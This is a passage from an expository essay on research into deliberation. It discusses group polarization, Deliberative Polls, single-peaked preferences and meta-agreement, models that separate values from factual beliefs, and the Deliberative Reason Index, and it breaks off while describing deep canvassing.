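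That inference depends on an assumption nobody can check, because it compares people's actual opinions with those they would hold after unlimited information and thought. Luskin and colleagues admit we never know these ideal opinions, which they define as the ones that best fit each person's values and interests. Their theory therefore leaves open how far apart people would be after such reflection.

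Another objection is that the study averages over groups with very different starting points. Stoner's groups hardly moved on questions where they had started near the middle, so a group that begins at 0.52 is a weak test of group polarization. Including many such groups could hide an effect among groups that leaned strongly one way, so separate results for those groups would be useful.

Luskin and colleagues also found that advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other. Better-educated members moved 0.057 towards the less educated, who moved 0.023 towards them. Part of this apparent convergence may be a statistical effect. People answer surveys somewhat erratically, so chance can exaggerate the difference between two sets of members in the first survey. When it does, the difference will tend to shrink in the next survey even if nobody has been persuaded.

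The study does not contradict the Colorado experiment, because it did not deliberately group like-minded people together. Sunstein had already accepted in 2000 that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarize, and attributed this to their unusual setting. Luskin and colleagues largely agree, pointing to the random mixing of participants and the absence of any joint decision. The Colorado groups were like-minded and also trying to reach a decision, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered.

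### Like-minded groups with rules and moderators

*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) reports a Finnish experiment that came closer to separating the effect of who takes part from the effect of how the discussion is run. The researchers surveyed people's attitudes to immigration, then randomly assigned those with permissive or restrictive views to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four members from each side. All the groups followed the norms and procedures of deliberation.

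Participants with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they talked only with others who shared those attitudes, contrary to what group polarization predicts. The like-minded and mixed groups also learned at a similar rate. This is good evidence that a like-minded group need not become more extreme. The result does not by itself show that the two sides converged, because people who already favoured immigration would have moved further from the centre if they had also become more tolerant.

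The experiment varied the groups' membership but not their rules. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund kept the groups like-minded and tested whether introducing deliberative norms would reduce polarization. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues concluded in a closely related article, *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish", 2018), that discussion rules combined with moderation do counteract polarization.

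Both explanations of group polarization suggest why this might work. Briefing materials can supply arguments that no one in a like-minded group would have raised, and a moderator can make sure the group considers them. Rules that encourage people to listen and give reasons may also make it less rewarding to outdo the others. If supplying the missing arguments accounts for most of the effect, people with the opposing view may not need to be in the room, as long as someone presents their case fairly.

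Like-minded groups may not always need rules to avoid polarizing. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had like-minded and mixed groups play a three-round game about dividing money. They expected deliberation to polarize the like-minded groups, but it moderated people's preferences instead. A preprint describing the same design, *Deliberation and Polarization*, reports on 216 participants who divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. This choice is closer to a measure of values than most survey questions are, because it shows what people will give up for strangers. However, groups had to settle on a division by unanimity or median vote, so some of the moderation may have come from the need to reach a decision.

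A moderate opinion is also not necessarily a better one. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) compared participants in a Finnish immigration experiment whose opinions became more extreme with those whose opinions became more moderate. The two sets of people had similar social backgrounds and similar cognitive and emotional profiles. Lindell and colleagues reject the usual view that moderation is a good result of deliberation and polarization a suspicious one. Someone who thinks a practice is wrong, and then learns that it does more harm than she realised, has good reason to oppose it more strongly.

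### Whose agreement counts

Group polarization makes agreement within a group poor evidence that people's values converge in general. Sunstein points out that if one group slightly favours a proposal and another slightly opposes it, the two can end up far apart when members talk only within their own group. Members of both might sincerely say that they had thought the matter through. Anyone who wants to know what people would value on reflection therefore has to decide whom those people should reflect with.

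Mixed groups have problems too, because their members tend to give the least weight to people of low status, who at various times and places have included women, African Americans and people with little education. Sunstein therefore thinks that such people sometimes need to talk among themselves first, so that they can develop views a mixed group would have ignored. He accepts that this separation can also breed fanaticism. Deliberative Polls show little domination by advantaged members on average, which suggests that good design can limit their influence. But this measure tracks only where opinions moved, so it would miss an argument that nobody felt able to make.

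A group can also be mixed in one respect and like-minded in others. The Finnish groups with four members from each side were balanced on immigration, but any assumption both sides shared could go unchallenged.

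## Agreement on what the choice is about without agreement on the answer

Members of the small groups in Deliberative Polls changed their minds a good deal, yet they finished almost as far apart as they started. They may still have reached meta-agreement, which is agreement about what divided them. Political scientists look for signs of this in how people rank options. A group whose rankings fit a single scale can reach a stable decision by voting, even if its members want different things.

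### Majority cycles

Suppose nine people have to choose between a coal plant, a gas plant and a wind farm. The table gives their rankings, from best to worst, before and after a discussion.

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First three | coal, gas, wind | coal, gas, wind |
| Second three | gas, wind, coal | gas, wind, coal |
| Last three | wind, coal, gas | wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, coal beats gas by six votes to three, gas beats wind by six to three, and wind beats coal by six to three. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and political scientists call it a majority cycle. If the nine voters choose between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. The political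 scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such paradoxes make democracy less meaningful.

The last three voters want wind most, and at first they put coal second because local mines would supply it. During the discussion they hear how much cleaner gas is, and they swap their second and third choices. Gas now beats both coal and wind by six votes to three, which ends the cycle even though nobody's first choice has changed.

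The cycle has gone because the rankings are now single-peaked. They all fit the left-to-right order coal, gas, wind, and each voter likes the options less the further they lie in either direction from his or her favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked rankings always produce a winner. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the middle voter's favourite, which here is gas. Gas beats coal with the votes of the middle voter and everyone to the right, and it beats wind with the votes of the middle voter and everyone to the left.

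### Measuring how well rankings fit a scale

In a large sample, at least one person's ranking will almost certainly not fit the same scale as the others. Researchers therefore measure proximity to single-peakedness, *S = m/n*, where *n* is the number of people and *m* is the largest number whose rankings all fit one scale. Before the discussion, six of the nine rankings fit the order coal, gas, wind, and no other order fits more, so *S* is 2/3. After the discussion, all nine fit, so *S* is 1.

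With three options, *S* is at least 2/3 unless some people rank options equally. A ranking fails to fit a scale only if it puts the scale's middle option last. At least one option comes last for no more than a third of the people, and a scale with that option in the middle fits everyone else. For *k* options the minimum is 2^(k−1)/k!, which is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five.

Researchers can measure substantive agreement separately by squaring the share of people who put each option first and adding up the squares. The result, *A*, is 1 if everyone has the same favourite and 1/*k* if favourites are evenly spread across the *k* options. In the example, *S* rises from its minimum to its maximum while *A* stays at its minimum of 1/3.

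### Thirteen issues in nine Deliberative Polls

In an essay first published in 1992, the political theorist David Miller (2003) argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) were the first to test this idea on real deliberators, using nine Deliberative Polls in which participants had ranked options on a total of thirteen issues.

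Six of the polls were for Texas electricity companies, whose customers ranked ways of meeting demand, such as conservation, fossil fuels and renewable energy. In three of these they also ranked broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The other polls dealt with the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut. List and colleagues expected *S* to rise most on low-salience issues, which had received little public attention, because people would already have discussed the others a good deal.

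| Issues | Average *S*, before and after | Average *A*, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience: electricity policies (six polls), sharing tax revenue in New Haven | 0.49, 0.63 | 0.44, 0.35 |
| Moderate salience: electricity goals (three polls) | 0.31, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.27 |
| High salience: New Haven airport, Australian republic, British monarchy | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.47, 0.49 |

*S* rose on all ten issues of low or moderate salience and, on average, hardly changed on the other three. The pattern remains when List and colleagues adjust for the number of options, which differed between issues and affects how far *S* can rise.

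Substantive agreement rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. *S* tended to rise more where substantive agreement fell, and List and colleagues conclude that on these issues people who came to disagree more also came to agree more about what they were disagreeing about. But the correlation is only −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with thirteen issues. The results support much better the weaker claim that *S* can rise without people coming to favour the same option.

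In the poll for SWEPCO, one of the Texas companies, for example, 103 of the 149 people who named a first choice at the start wanted wind or solar plants. By the end, 115 of 224 put conservation first and 65 put wind or solar first. *A* fell from 0.52 to 0.37, while *S* rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

Part of the rise in *S* may come from people forming a ranking for the first time, rather than from people adopting a shared view of the options. Someone with no clear preferences may not fit any scale, and of SWEPCO's 232 participants, 75 more named a first choice at the end than at the start. This probably cannot explain every case. On revenue sharing in New Haven, *S* rose from 0.52 to 0.80, so about 38 more people fitted the scale, but only ten more named a first choice.

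Deliberation also had no actual cycle to remove. On all thirteen issues, one option could already beat or tie with every other before the event. The benefit of a higher *S* is that it makes a cycle less likely, which List and colleagues confirmed with a million randomly generated sets of rankings.

In Australia the two kinds of agreement moved in opposite directions. Participants ranked a republic with a president elected by the public, a republic with a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. The number who put appointment by parliament first rose from 69 to 209, and substantive agreement rose with it, but *S* fell from 0.83 to 0.78. The scale that fitted most people had changed, with direct election in the middle before the event and appointment by parliament in the middle afterwards. Many of the less knowledgeable participants still had rankings that fitted the old scale.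 Among people who were interviewed but did not attend, neither the scale nor the winning option changed.

The rankings of electricity goals come closest to a measure of values. Participants' rankings fitted a common scale somewhat better after deliberation, but agreement about which goal mattered most hardly changed, even though support for individual goals shifted. In the SWEPCO poll, the number of people whose top goal was using renewable resources fell from 83 to 37, while the number whose top goal was avoiding dependence on any one resource rose from 34 to 104. Both goals are probably means to something else, such as clean air or a reliable supply, so new factual beliefs could explain much of the change.

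### A shared understanding or a copied ranking

Rankings can come to fit one scale through meta-agreement, which List and colleagues break into three steps. In a discussion of energy, people first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn where each option falls on that scale, with coal the cheapest and dirtiest, wind the most expensive and cleanest, and gas in between. Finally, each person picks a favourite point on the scale and ranks the options by how close they are to it. An environmentalist and someone worried about bills will rank the options in opposite orders, but each can understand the other's reasons.

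People may also copy their party leaders' ranking of the options because they trust those leaders. If all the leaders' rankings fit one scale, the public's rankings will fit it too, even if most people could not say what the scale measures. *S* would rise just as much, but this would not be shared understanding, because followers need not understand one another's reasons or even their own side's.

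Simple conformity can have a similar effect. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), simulated voters, who had no reasons for their rankings, adjusted them to match the majority view among voters with similar rankings. Cycles became rarer when a wide enough range of rankings influenced each voter, and fewer different rankings survived.

To find out which route the participants had taken, List and colleagues split them by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. They used this score rather than the improvement because people who start with a high score have little room to improve. *S* rose by an average of 0.147 among the more knowledgeable half and 0.052 among the rest. On the three high-salience issues, it rose by 0.081 in the first group and fell by 0.106 in the second, which explains why there was no overall gain on those issues.

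This pattern suggests that learning and thought played a part, since people who were only copying would not need to learn much. But nobody assigned participants to learn more or less. Those who learned most may have been the most educated or attentive, and attentive people are also better at noticing which politicians support what.

The scale may also have come from the organisers. List and colleagues found that, at both high and lower levels of salience, *S* rose most on the two New Haven issues, where the wording of the options made their order fairly obvious. On revenue sharing, for instance, the options ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. Participants who take a scale from the questionnaire really do agree on how to see the choice, but they haven't worked out that agreement together. However, *S* also rose on most of the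 electricity questions, where the order was less obvious.

### The New Haven experiment

The New Haven poll was also an experiment that tested whether the formal sessions had caused the changes. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes the poll, which brought together residents of the city and its surrounding towns in March 2002 to discuss whether the regional airport should expand its passenger service and whether towns should share the property taxes they collected from new businesses. Of 1,032 people interviewed, 133 came.

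All the participants received briefing materials on both subjects. The researchers then randomly assigned half of the sixteen small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the same questions by telephone before the event, on paper after the first session, and on paper again at the end of the weekend. After the first session, both halves had done the same reading, met the same kind of strangers and spent the same time in discussion, but they had discussed different subjects. If the reading or the general experience of the weekend caused the changes in their answers, both halves should have changed about equally on both subjects by then.

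They did not do so on revenue sharing. Farrar and colleagues measured policy opinions on an index from −1 to 1, where higher scores meant a preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control.

| Revenue sharing | Telephone interview | After first session | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, revenue sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Opinion, airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
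| *S*, revenue sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| *S*, airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Opinion and *S* both changed mainly when a group discussed the subject. The groups that began with revenue sharing moved by 0.31 on the opinion index for that subject during the first session, while the groups that began with the airport did not move on it until they discussed it too. Because people in a group influence one another, 132 people in sixteen groups provide weaker evidence than 132 independent people would, but the contrast is large and appears twice.

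Opinion on the airport changed much less, moving by only 0.11 over the whole weekend, towards ending the service rather than expanding it. In the first period, opinion moved more in the groups that discussed the airport first than in the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds. In the previous year the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

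Average opinion on revenue sharing shifted a lot, but substantive agreement did not increase. List and colleagues' figures for the same poll show that the number of people who ranked voluntary agreements first rose from 14 to 51. Most of that gain came from local control, which fell from 43 to 23. State incentives kept nearly all their support, and *A* stayed at about 0.31. More people supported some form of voluntary sharing, and their rankings fitted one scale much better, but they were as divided as before over which option was best.

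The experiment cannot show which part of the sessions mattered, because each combined a small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts. The participants may have worked out the scale together or heard it from the panel.

### How much meta-agreement asks of people

Supporters of meta-agreement say it is easier to reach than consensus and more respectful of differences. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, dispute both claims. They accept that rankings will be single-peaked if people complete all three steps, and they do not call the idea incoherent. They object that writers often define meta-agreement as the first step alone, which makes it look much less demanding than it is.

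Jonathan Aldred had already shown in 2004 that the first step, agreeing on what a choice is about, is not enough. People might agree that a choice of hairstyle is about colour, but colours have no natural order. They might agree that it is about length, which has an order, and still prefer very short or very long hair to anything in between.

The second step requires people to agree on the facts. Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political arguments are about facts, because people often share a goal but disagree about which policy would achieve it. People must also mean the same thing by the words they use. Supporters of "gender equality" may disagree over whether compulsory maternity leave promotes or damages it, because they have different ideas of what an equal society would look like.

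For people to share a scale and still disagree, the scale must also have a different value at each end, such as low cost and clean air, and the two values must put the options in exactly opposite orders. If everyone agreed that a single value, such as security, should decide the matter, and agreed on how much security each option offered, they would all rank the options identically, which would be substantive agreement. Suppose the nine voters learn that wind power is cheaper than gas but still more expensive than coal. Anyone who cares only about cost should now rank coal first, wind second and gas last, which no longer fits the order coal, gas, wind. Better information has made the rankings less single-peaked, although nobody has become confused or changed their values.

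Ottonelli and Porello also worry about people who see the choice differently. In the energy example, the last three voters originally put coal above gas because of the local mines. This is a sensible reason, but it doesn't fit on a scale from cheap to clean, and someone committed to that scale might call their ranking irrational. *S* reaches 1 only when the mines stop affecting how they rank the options. A rise in *S* may therefore mean that people understand the choice better, or that a minority's concern is no longer being considered. Supporters such as John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, who describe several wider kinds of meta-consensus, say that a shared dimension can remain provisional and open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello reply that pluralism means different outlooks existing side by side, not just the chance to replace one shared outlook with another.

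They add that people can reach substantive agreement (on the answer) without meta-agreement (on what the choice is about). In many countries, feminists and liberals of different kinds have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while holding quite different ideas of equality. This makes it harder to treat either kind of agreement as evidence of shared values. People may choose the same policy for different reasons, or they may share a scale because their opposed values rank the options in reverse order.

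This limits what a rise in *S* can show about the people who did the ranking, but it doesn't undermine the measurements, since *S* measures how well rankings fit together whatever the cause.

### When participants favour their own views

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) question whether deliberation reliably protects against cycles. They simulated groups of people who revise their preferences rationally after hearing from one another. When participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them, whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

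Rafiee Rad and Roy also consider people who like two or more options equally. Such a person's preferences may have a plateau of equally good options instead of a single peak, with options on either side becoming less attractive. They found that deliberation tended to bring simulated preferences closer to this single-plateaued pattern. They argue that coherent group decisions require this pattern when people may be indifferent between options, and that the usual meta-agreement explanation does not carry over to it. List and colleagues found that real participants are often indifferent.

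Real people may not change their minds by the rules a simulation uses, and the Deliberative Polls offer only a loose comparison. Strong attachment to one's own view is probably most common on well-known issues, and *S* fell among the less knowledgeable participants on these issues. But List and colleagues did not measure how biased anyone was, and they attribute the fall on two of the three issues mainly to a change in the best-fitting scale. A better test would measure people's attachment to their opinions beforehand and compare the rankings of strongly and weakly attached groups after they had discussed the same issue.

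## Studies that separate values from facts and policy opinions

A ranking records what someone prefers but not why, so a change in it may come from new factual beliefs, new values or both. A simple model keeps these apart. Anna and Ben are deciding how strongly to support replacing their town's diesel buses with electric ones. Each estimates the benefit to the environment and the cost to the town, from 0 (none) to 1 (very large), and gives each consideration a weight that reflects how much it matters to them:

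*support = (weight on environment × expected benefit) − (weight on cost × expected cost)*

The weights stand for values and the estimates for factual beliefs. Anna gives the environment a weight of 3 and cost a weight of 1, and Ben does the reverse. Anna expects a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, while Ben expects 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Anna's support | Ben's support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.1 | −2.2 | 4.3 |
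| Same weights, shared estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Original estimates, both weights now 2 for both people | 1.0 | −1.2 | 2.2 |

If discussion leads them to the same estimates, the gap falls from 4.3 to 1.6 and Ben goes from firm opposition to indifference, although neither has changed what they care about. The remaining 1.6 is a difference in values, but its size still depends on the estimates they agree on. If they had agreed that both the benefit and the cost would be very large, at 0.9 each, the gap would be 3.6. Two people can therefore accept all the same facts and stay almost as far apart as they were.

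The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which they come to share weights but keep their original estimates. The gap narrows too, so a survey that measured only support could not distinguish the two cases. Researchers also need to measure values and factual beliefs before and after deliberation. The model also leaves out the influence that people's values can have on their factual beliefs. For example, Anna may expect cleaner air partly because she wants it.

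### What the first Deliberative Poll measured

Fishkin and his colleagues held a Deliberative Poll on crime in Manchester in 1994. *Considered Opinions* reports that the 301 participants answered questions about policy, the facts and their values. But the researchers asked about values only once, before the event, because they expected little change, so the poll cannot show whether values changed.

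Factual beliefs did change. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Participants also agreed more that prison hardens criminals and that addiction to illegal drugs is a major cause of crime. Their policy opinions changed in line with these beliefs. They became less keen on sending offenders to prison and on longer sentences, and more willing to consider alternatives for criminals who posed no great threat.

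The researchers combined most of the policy questions into five indices, each running from 0 to 1, and checked whether the better-informed participants had moved further. On four of the five indices, those who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved about 7 to 10 per cent of the scale further than those who answered none correctly, in the same direction as the participants as a whole. This suggests that learning contributed to the changes, although people who learn a lot may differ in other ways from people who don't.

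After participants learned the same facts, the standard deviation of their opinions, which measures how spread out they were, rose slightly on four of the five indices. On punishment it rose from 0.157 to 0.180, even as the average became less severe. It fell only on support for tackling the social causes of crime, such as poor discipline in schools, from 0.176 to 0.136. If the weekend mainly corrected factual beliefs, as seems likely, those corrections shifted average opinion without producing convergence.

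### Whether opinions move in the direction of particular values

Researchers can also look for signs of changing values across many polls. If deliberation makes people care more about equality, for example, they should tend to move towards egalitarian positions whatever the topic. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) tested this with 65 survey statements from Deliberative Polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how far each statement expressed each of five outlooks. The researchers calculated whether support had risen more for statements with higher ratings.

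| Outlook | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberalism, as opposed to conservatism | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism (seeing issues across national borders) | 0.21 |
| Sustainability | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.17 |
| Collectivism, as opposed to individualism | 0.11 |

Participants did not generally move left or right, but they moved somewhat towards cosmopolitan statements. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much support changed. The results for egalitarianism and collectivism are weaker. Gastil and colleagues report that both pass a lenient test of significance, but a correlation of 0.11 is too small to pass with 65 statements, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong.

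They then divided the statements into 25 factual beliefs, 19 personal opinions and 21 policy recommendations. The clearest patterns were among the factual beliefs, where the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. One of these beliefs was that free trade creates jobs because it lets a country sell more abroad. Someone who comes to believe this has moved towards a cosmopolitan statement by changing an estimate in the model, but she may have kept the same weights and still care only about jobs in her own country.

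Gastil and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method. They had access only to statements on which average opinion had changed significantly, so they could not see how often deliberation left opinions unchanged. The personal opinions category is also a poor measure of values, since it includes approval of a particular education law. They suggest that factual statements may have shown the strongest effects because Deliberative Polls emphasize information, and that a method built around discussing values might produce different results.

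EuroPolis, a 2009 Deliberative Poll of citizens from across the European Union, fits the cosmopolitan pattern. According to *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (2012), participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the European Union than a control group. A change in values could explain all three shifts, but so could new beliefs about each subject. The article examines five possible mechanisms.

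Gastil and colleagues propose one reason the shift might not last. Organisers of deliberative events ask people to think about the common good and treat one another as equals. Hearing this all weekend may bring collective and egalitarian values to the front of people's minds when they fill in the final questionnaire. This effect, which psychologists call priming, would lead people to rely more on those values in their answers without holding them more strongly.

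### Matching preferences with considerations

Other researchers ask whether people who differ more in their beliefs and values also differ more in the policies they want. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure this with a Deliberative Reason Index, which builds on Niemeyer's earlier work with Dryzek. They argue that in a group that reasons well together, two people should disagree about policy about as much as they differ in how they see the issue.

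To calculate the index, the researchers give each participant some 20 to 40 statements about the issue to arrange from "most agree" to "most disagree". These are the considerations, and they include both values and factual beliefs. Each participant also ranks a small set of policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate two correlations, *r₁* between their responses to the statements and *r₂* between their rankings of the policies. The pair's inconsistency is

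*d = |r₁ − r₂| / √2*

which is the distance from a line on which the two correlations are equal. If Anna and Ben have correlations of 0.7 on considerations and −0.2 on policies, *d* is about 0.64. They see the issue alike but want different things. If both correlations are −0.5, *d* is 0, because their disagreement about policy is just what one would expect from their disagreement about everything else. The index combines the distances for all the pairs, so that smaller distances give a higher score. A random pattern scores about 0.

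A group can therefore score highly while remaining divided. Niemeyer and colleagues look for higher-level agreement about which considerations matter and what follows from them, and they stress that they are not measuring consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this higher-level agreement a form of meta-consensus. It is broader than single-peakedness because it does not require everyone to place the options on one scale.

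Their most dramatic case is a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, Australia. Over four days, twelve jurors considered whether to surface the road with bitumen, upgrade it to an ordinary dirt road, stabilise its worst spots, leave it as it was or close it. They sorted statements that included a factual claim that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, and a principle that no development should take place in World Heritage areas.

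At the start, the jurors agreed fairly well about the considerations but not about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims made in the public debate by both environmental and pro-development campaigners, which had encouraged people to take sides. By the end, the jurors' policy rankings had come into line with the considerations they shared, and the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. They converged on policy largely by applying considerations they already agreed on, so they did not need new values.

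The Bloomfield jury was exceptional and had only twelve participants. The index also rose in 15 of the other 18 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, but usually by much less. Eleven of the 16 increases were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Taking part was associated with an average rise of about 0.11. Two of the studies had control groups, whose members answered the questions both times without deliberating.

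| Group | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, with a briefing on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, with rules written by participants and mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, control group | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Australian control group | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The control groups had only about 20 members each, but their results make it less likely that scores rise only because people answer the same questions twice. Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index was highest where participants had spent time at the start building trust and agreeing on their own rules. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations*, a follow-up covering 22 forums, notes that group building and voting procedures tended to occur together in the earlier data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

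Group pressure could raise the index if it made people conform on both considerations and policies. Niemeyer and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because participants answered in private and because pairs who still disagreed about both also became more consistent. A change in who answers can also raise the index. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left when they saw that their views would not prevail, and the group's score improved afterwards. A test of whether people in general converge would have to include those who left.

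The index also treats some reasonable disagreements as poor reasoning. Two jurors might respond alike to almost every statement about the Bloomfield Track and differ only on whether a World Heritage area should ever be open to development. If one of them considers that question decisive, they may rank the policies in opposite orders, both with good reasons. Yet this one difference in values will barely lower the correlation between their responses across all the statements. High agreement on considerations therefore does not prove that people share values, since most of the agreement may be about facts.

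### Information with and without discussion

Fishkin and colleagues think a good briefing would not change policy opinions as much as a weekend of deliberation, which suggests that learning facts is not the only reason people change their opinions. They rely on two studies in which information alone had little or no effect: the New Haven experiment and a poll on natural gas in Tanzania by Sandefur and colleagues (2020). They add that in a very partisan setting, information alone may make people hold their existing views more firmly.

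Discussion may help people take in facts they had already received, so its effect does not show that it works on their values. A participant may skim a briefing document at home and then grasp its main point when a neighbour at the table explains how it affected her. Niemeyer and colleagues also found that information could improve their index somewhat, although they had trouble separating its effect from that of discussion.

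*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people express for a position during discussion strongly predicts how the group's opinion later shifts. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but not when their arguments were new to the discussion. This fits the idea that people sometimes reconsider familiar points after hearing a good case for them, as well as learning new ones. But this is a correlation, and people may give better reasons for positions the group was already inclined to accept.

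Large surveys can test what people support after they read a briefing but don't discuss it with others. For some years, the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, has given survey respondents a briefing on an issue and asked them to evaluate arguments on both sides before answering. In early 2026 it ran two surveys, of 2,509 and 1,200 American adults. Its report *For 88 Policies, More Than Two-Thirds of Both Parties Agree* (2026) lists 112 policies with majority support among both Republicans and Democrats, including 88 on which more than two thirds of each party took the same position.

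Respondents to the new surveys answered the policy questions without the briefings. The researchers had chosen these policies because earlier surveys with briefings had found support for them in both parties. The results therefore show that people supported the policies with or without a briefing, not that the briefings brought the parties together. The figure of 112 also doesn't measure how much the parties agree overall, since the researchers set out to test policies on which they expected agreement. The samples came from opt-in online panels, so they may be less typical of the public.

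The agreement is still considerable. For instance, 86 per cent of Democrats and 90 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to cap drug prices based on prices in other developed countries. But majorities in both parties can support a policy for different reasons. If Anna and Ben expected the electric buses to bring a benefit of 0.6 at a cost of only 0.1, Anna's support would be 1.7 and Ben's 0.3. A survey would count both as in favour, although their values would differ as much as before.

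Some of the proposals seem designed to work this way. One would require employers to check that their workers are in the country legally and increase the number of work visas where there is demand for workers. 84 per cent of Democrats and 82 per cent of Republicans supported it. Some respondents may have cared mainly about enforcement and others mainly about opening legal routes, and the package offered something to both. That may be enough for a government that needs a majority, but the result is weak evidence of what the same people would choose if they could have only one half of the package.

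### New values or old ones newly applied

Questions that force a choice between two good things come closer to measuring how much weight people give to each. The Manchester poll included a few. When participants had to choose between the risk of convicting innocent people and the risk of letting guilty people go free, their average answer moved towards protecting the innocent, from 2.54 to 2.16 on a five-point scale, or about a tenth of the scale's length. When they had to choose between punishing criminals and reforming them, they moved slightly less, towards reform. On each question, more than a fifth of participants switched sides, but they switched in both directions, and some may have been answering carelessly.

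These are modest but real changes in something close to a value, and *Considered Opinions* suggests what may have caused the change on wrongful conviction. Experts who argued for defendants' rights asked participants to imagine being accused of a crime they had not committed, which many of them had probably seldom done before. People who imagine this for the first time may be applying a concern for the innocent that they always had to a new question, rather than acquiring a new concern.

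The model can represent this too. With the shared estimates of 0.6 and 0.2, Ben's support for the electric buses is 0. If he thinks only about the cost when he fills in a questionnaire, he leaves the environment out of the sum and his answer is −0.6. A reminder about air quality raises his answer to 0, and a researcher might conclude that he now cares more about the environment, even though his weight on it was 1 the whole time.

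One way to tell a change in values from a change in factual beliefs or policy opinions is to check whether it carries over to other questions, since someone who has come to value something more should give it more weight wherever it is relevant. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* partly tests this, using an American experiment that randomly assigned people to groups to discuss fiscal policy. It separates persuasion on particular policies from persuasion along a general left-right dimension, and finds both. Movement along the general dimension looks more like a change in values than a new opinion about one tax does. But the researchers infer that dimension from people's opinions on fiscal policy, and a single new belief, such as that the national debt is dangerous, could affect many of those opinions at once.

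The Manchester answers allow a rough version of the same test. If participants had come to care less about retribution, they should have softened on every kind of punishment. They did become less willing to jail offenders, and somewhat less inclined to give every murderer a life sentence. But their answers barely changed, on average, on the questions that depend more on what criminals deserve. Average support for the death penalty went from 3.80 to 3.79, and participants were as keen as before that prison life should be tougher and that life sentences should mean life. They changed their minds most about how many people to imprison and for how long, after learning that Britain already jailed more people than its neighbours and hearing that prison might not work.

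## Field experiments in persuasion: deep canvassing and moral reframing

The organisers of a Deliberative Poll present both sides of an issue and leave participants to decide, while a political canvasser tries to persuade voters of a particular view. Canvassing is therefore a poor model of free reflection, but researchers have tested it more rigorously than most deliberative events, with large randomised groups, placebo conversations and surveys months later. They have also tested techniques that appeal directly to what people care about. In deep canvassing, a canvasser and a voter exchange personal experiences in a long, non-judgmental conversation. In moral reframing, someone argues for a position in terms of values the listener already holds.

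### What happens on the doorstep

Gay-rights campaigners in Los Angeles developed deep canvassing after Californians voted to ban same-sex marriage in 2008, as the news site The Assembly reports. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested a version that community groups used in 2018 to change attitudes towards unauthorized immigrants.

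The canvasser knocks unannounced, checks that she has the right voter and asks what he thinks of a policy that affects immigrants. She asks what he sees on each side of the question and takes an interest in his answers without criticising them, however hostile. They then talk about immigrants they know, and the canvasser tells a story about one of them, or about herself if she is an immigrant. Next she asks the voter about a time when someone showed him compassion when he really needed it. Her follow-up questions might lead him to compare his experience with an immigrant's, and to say aloud something that conflicts with his original opinion. She waits until after this to correct common misconceptions and explain why she supports the policy. At the end she asks whether the conversation has changed his mind, and why. The average conversation lasts about 11 minutes.

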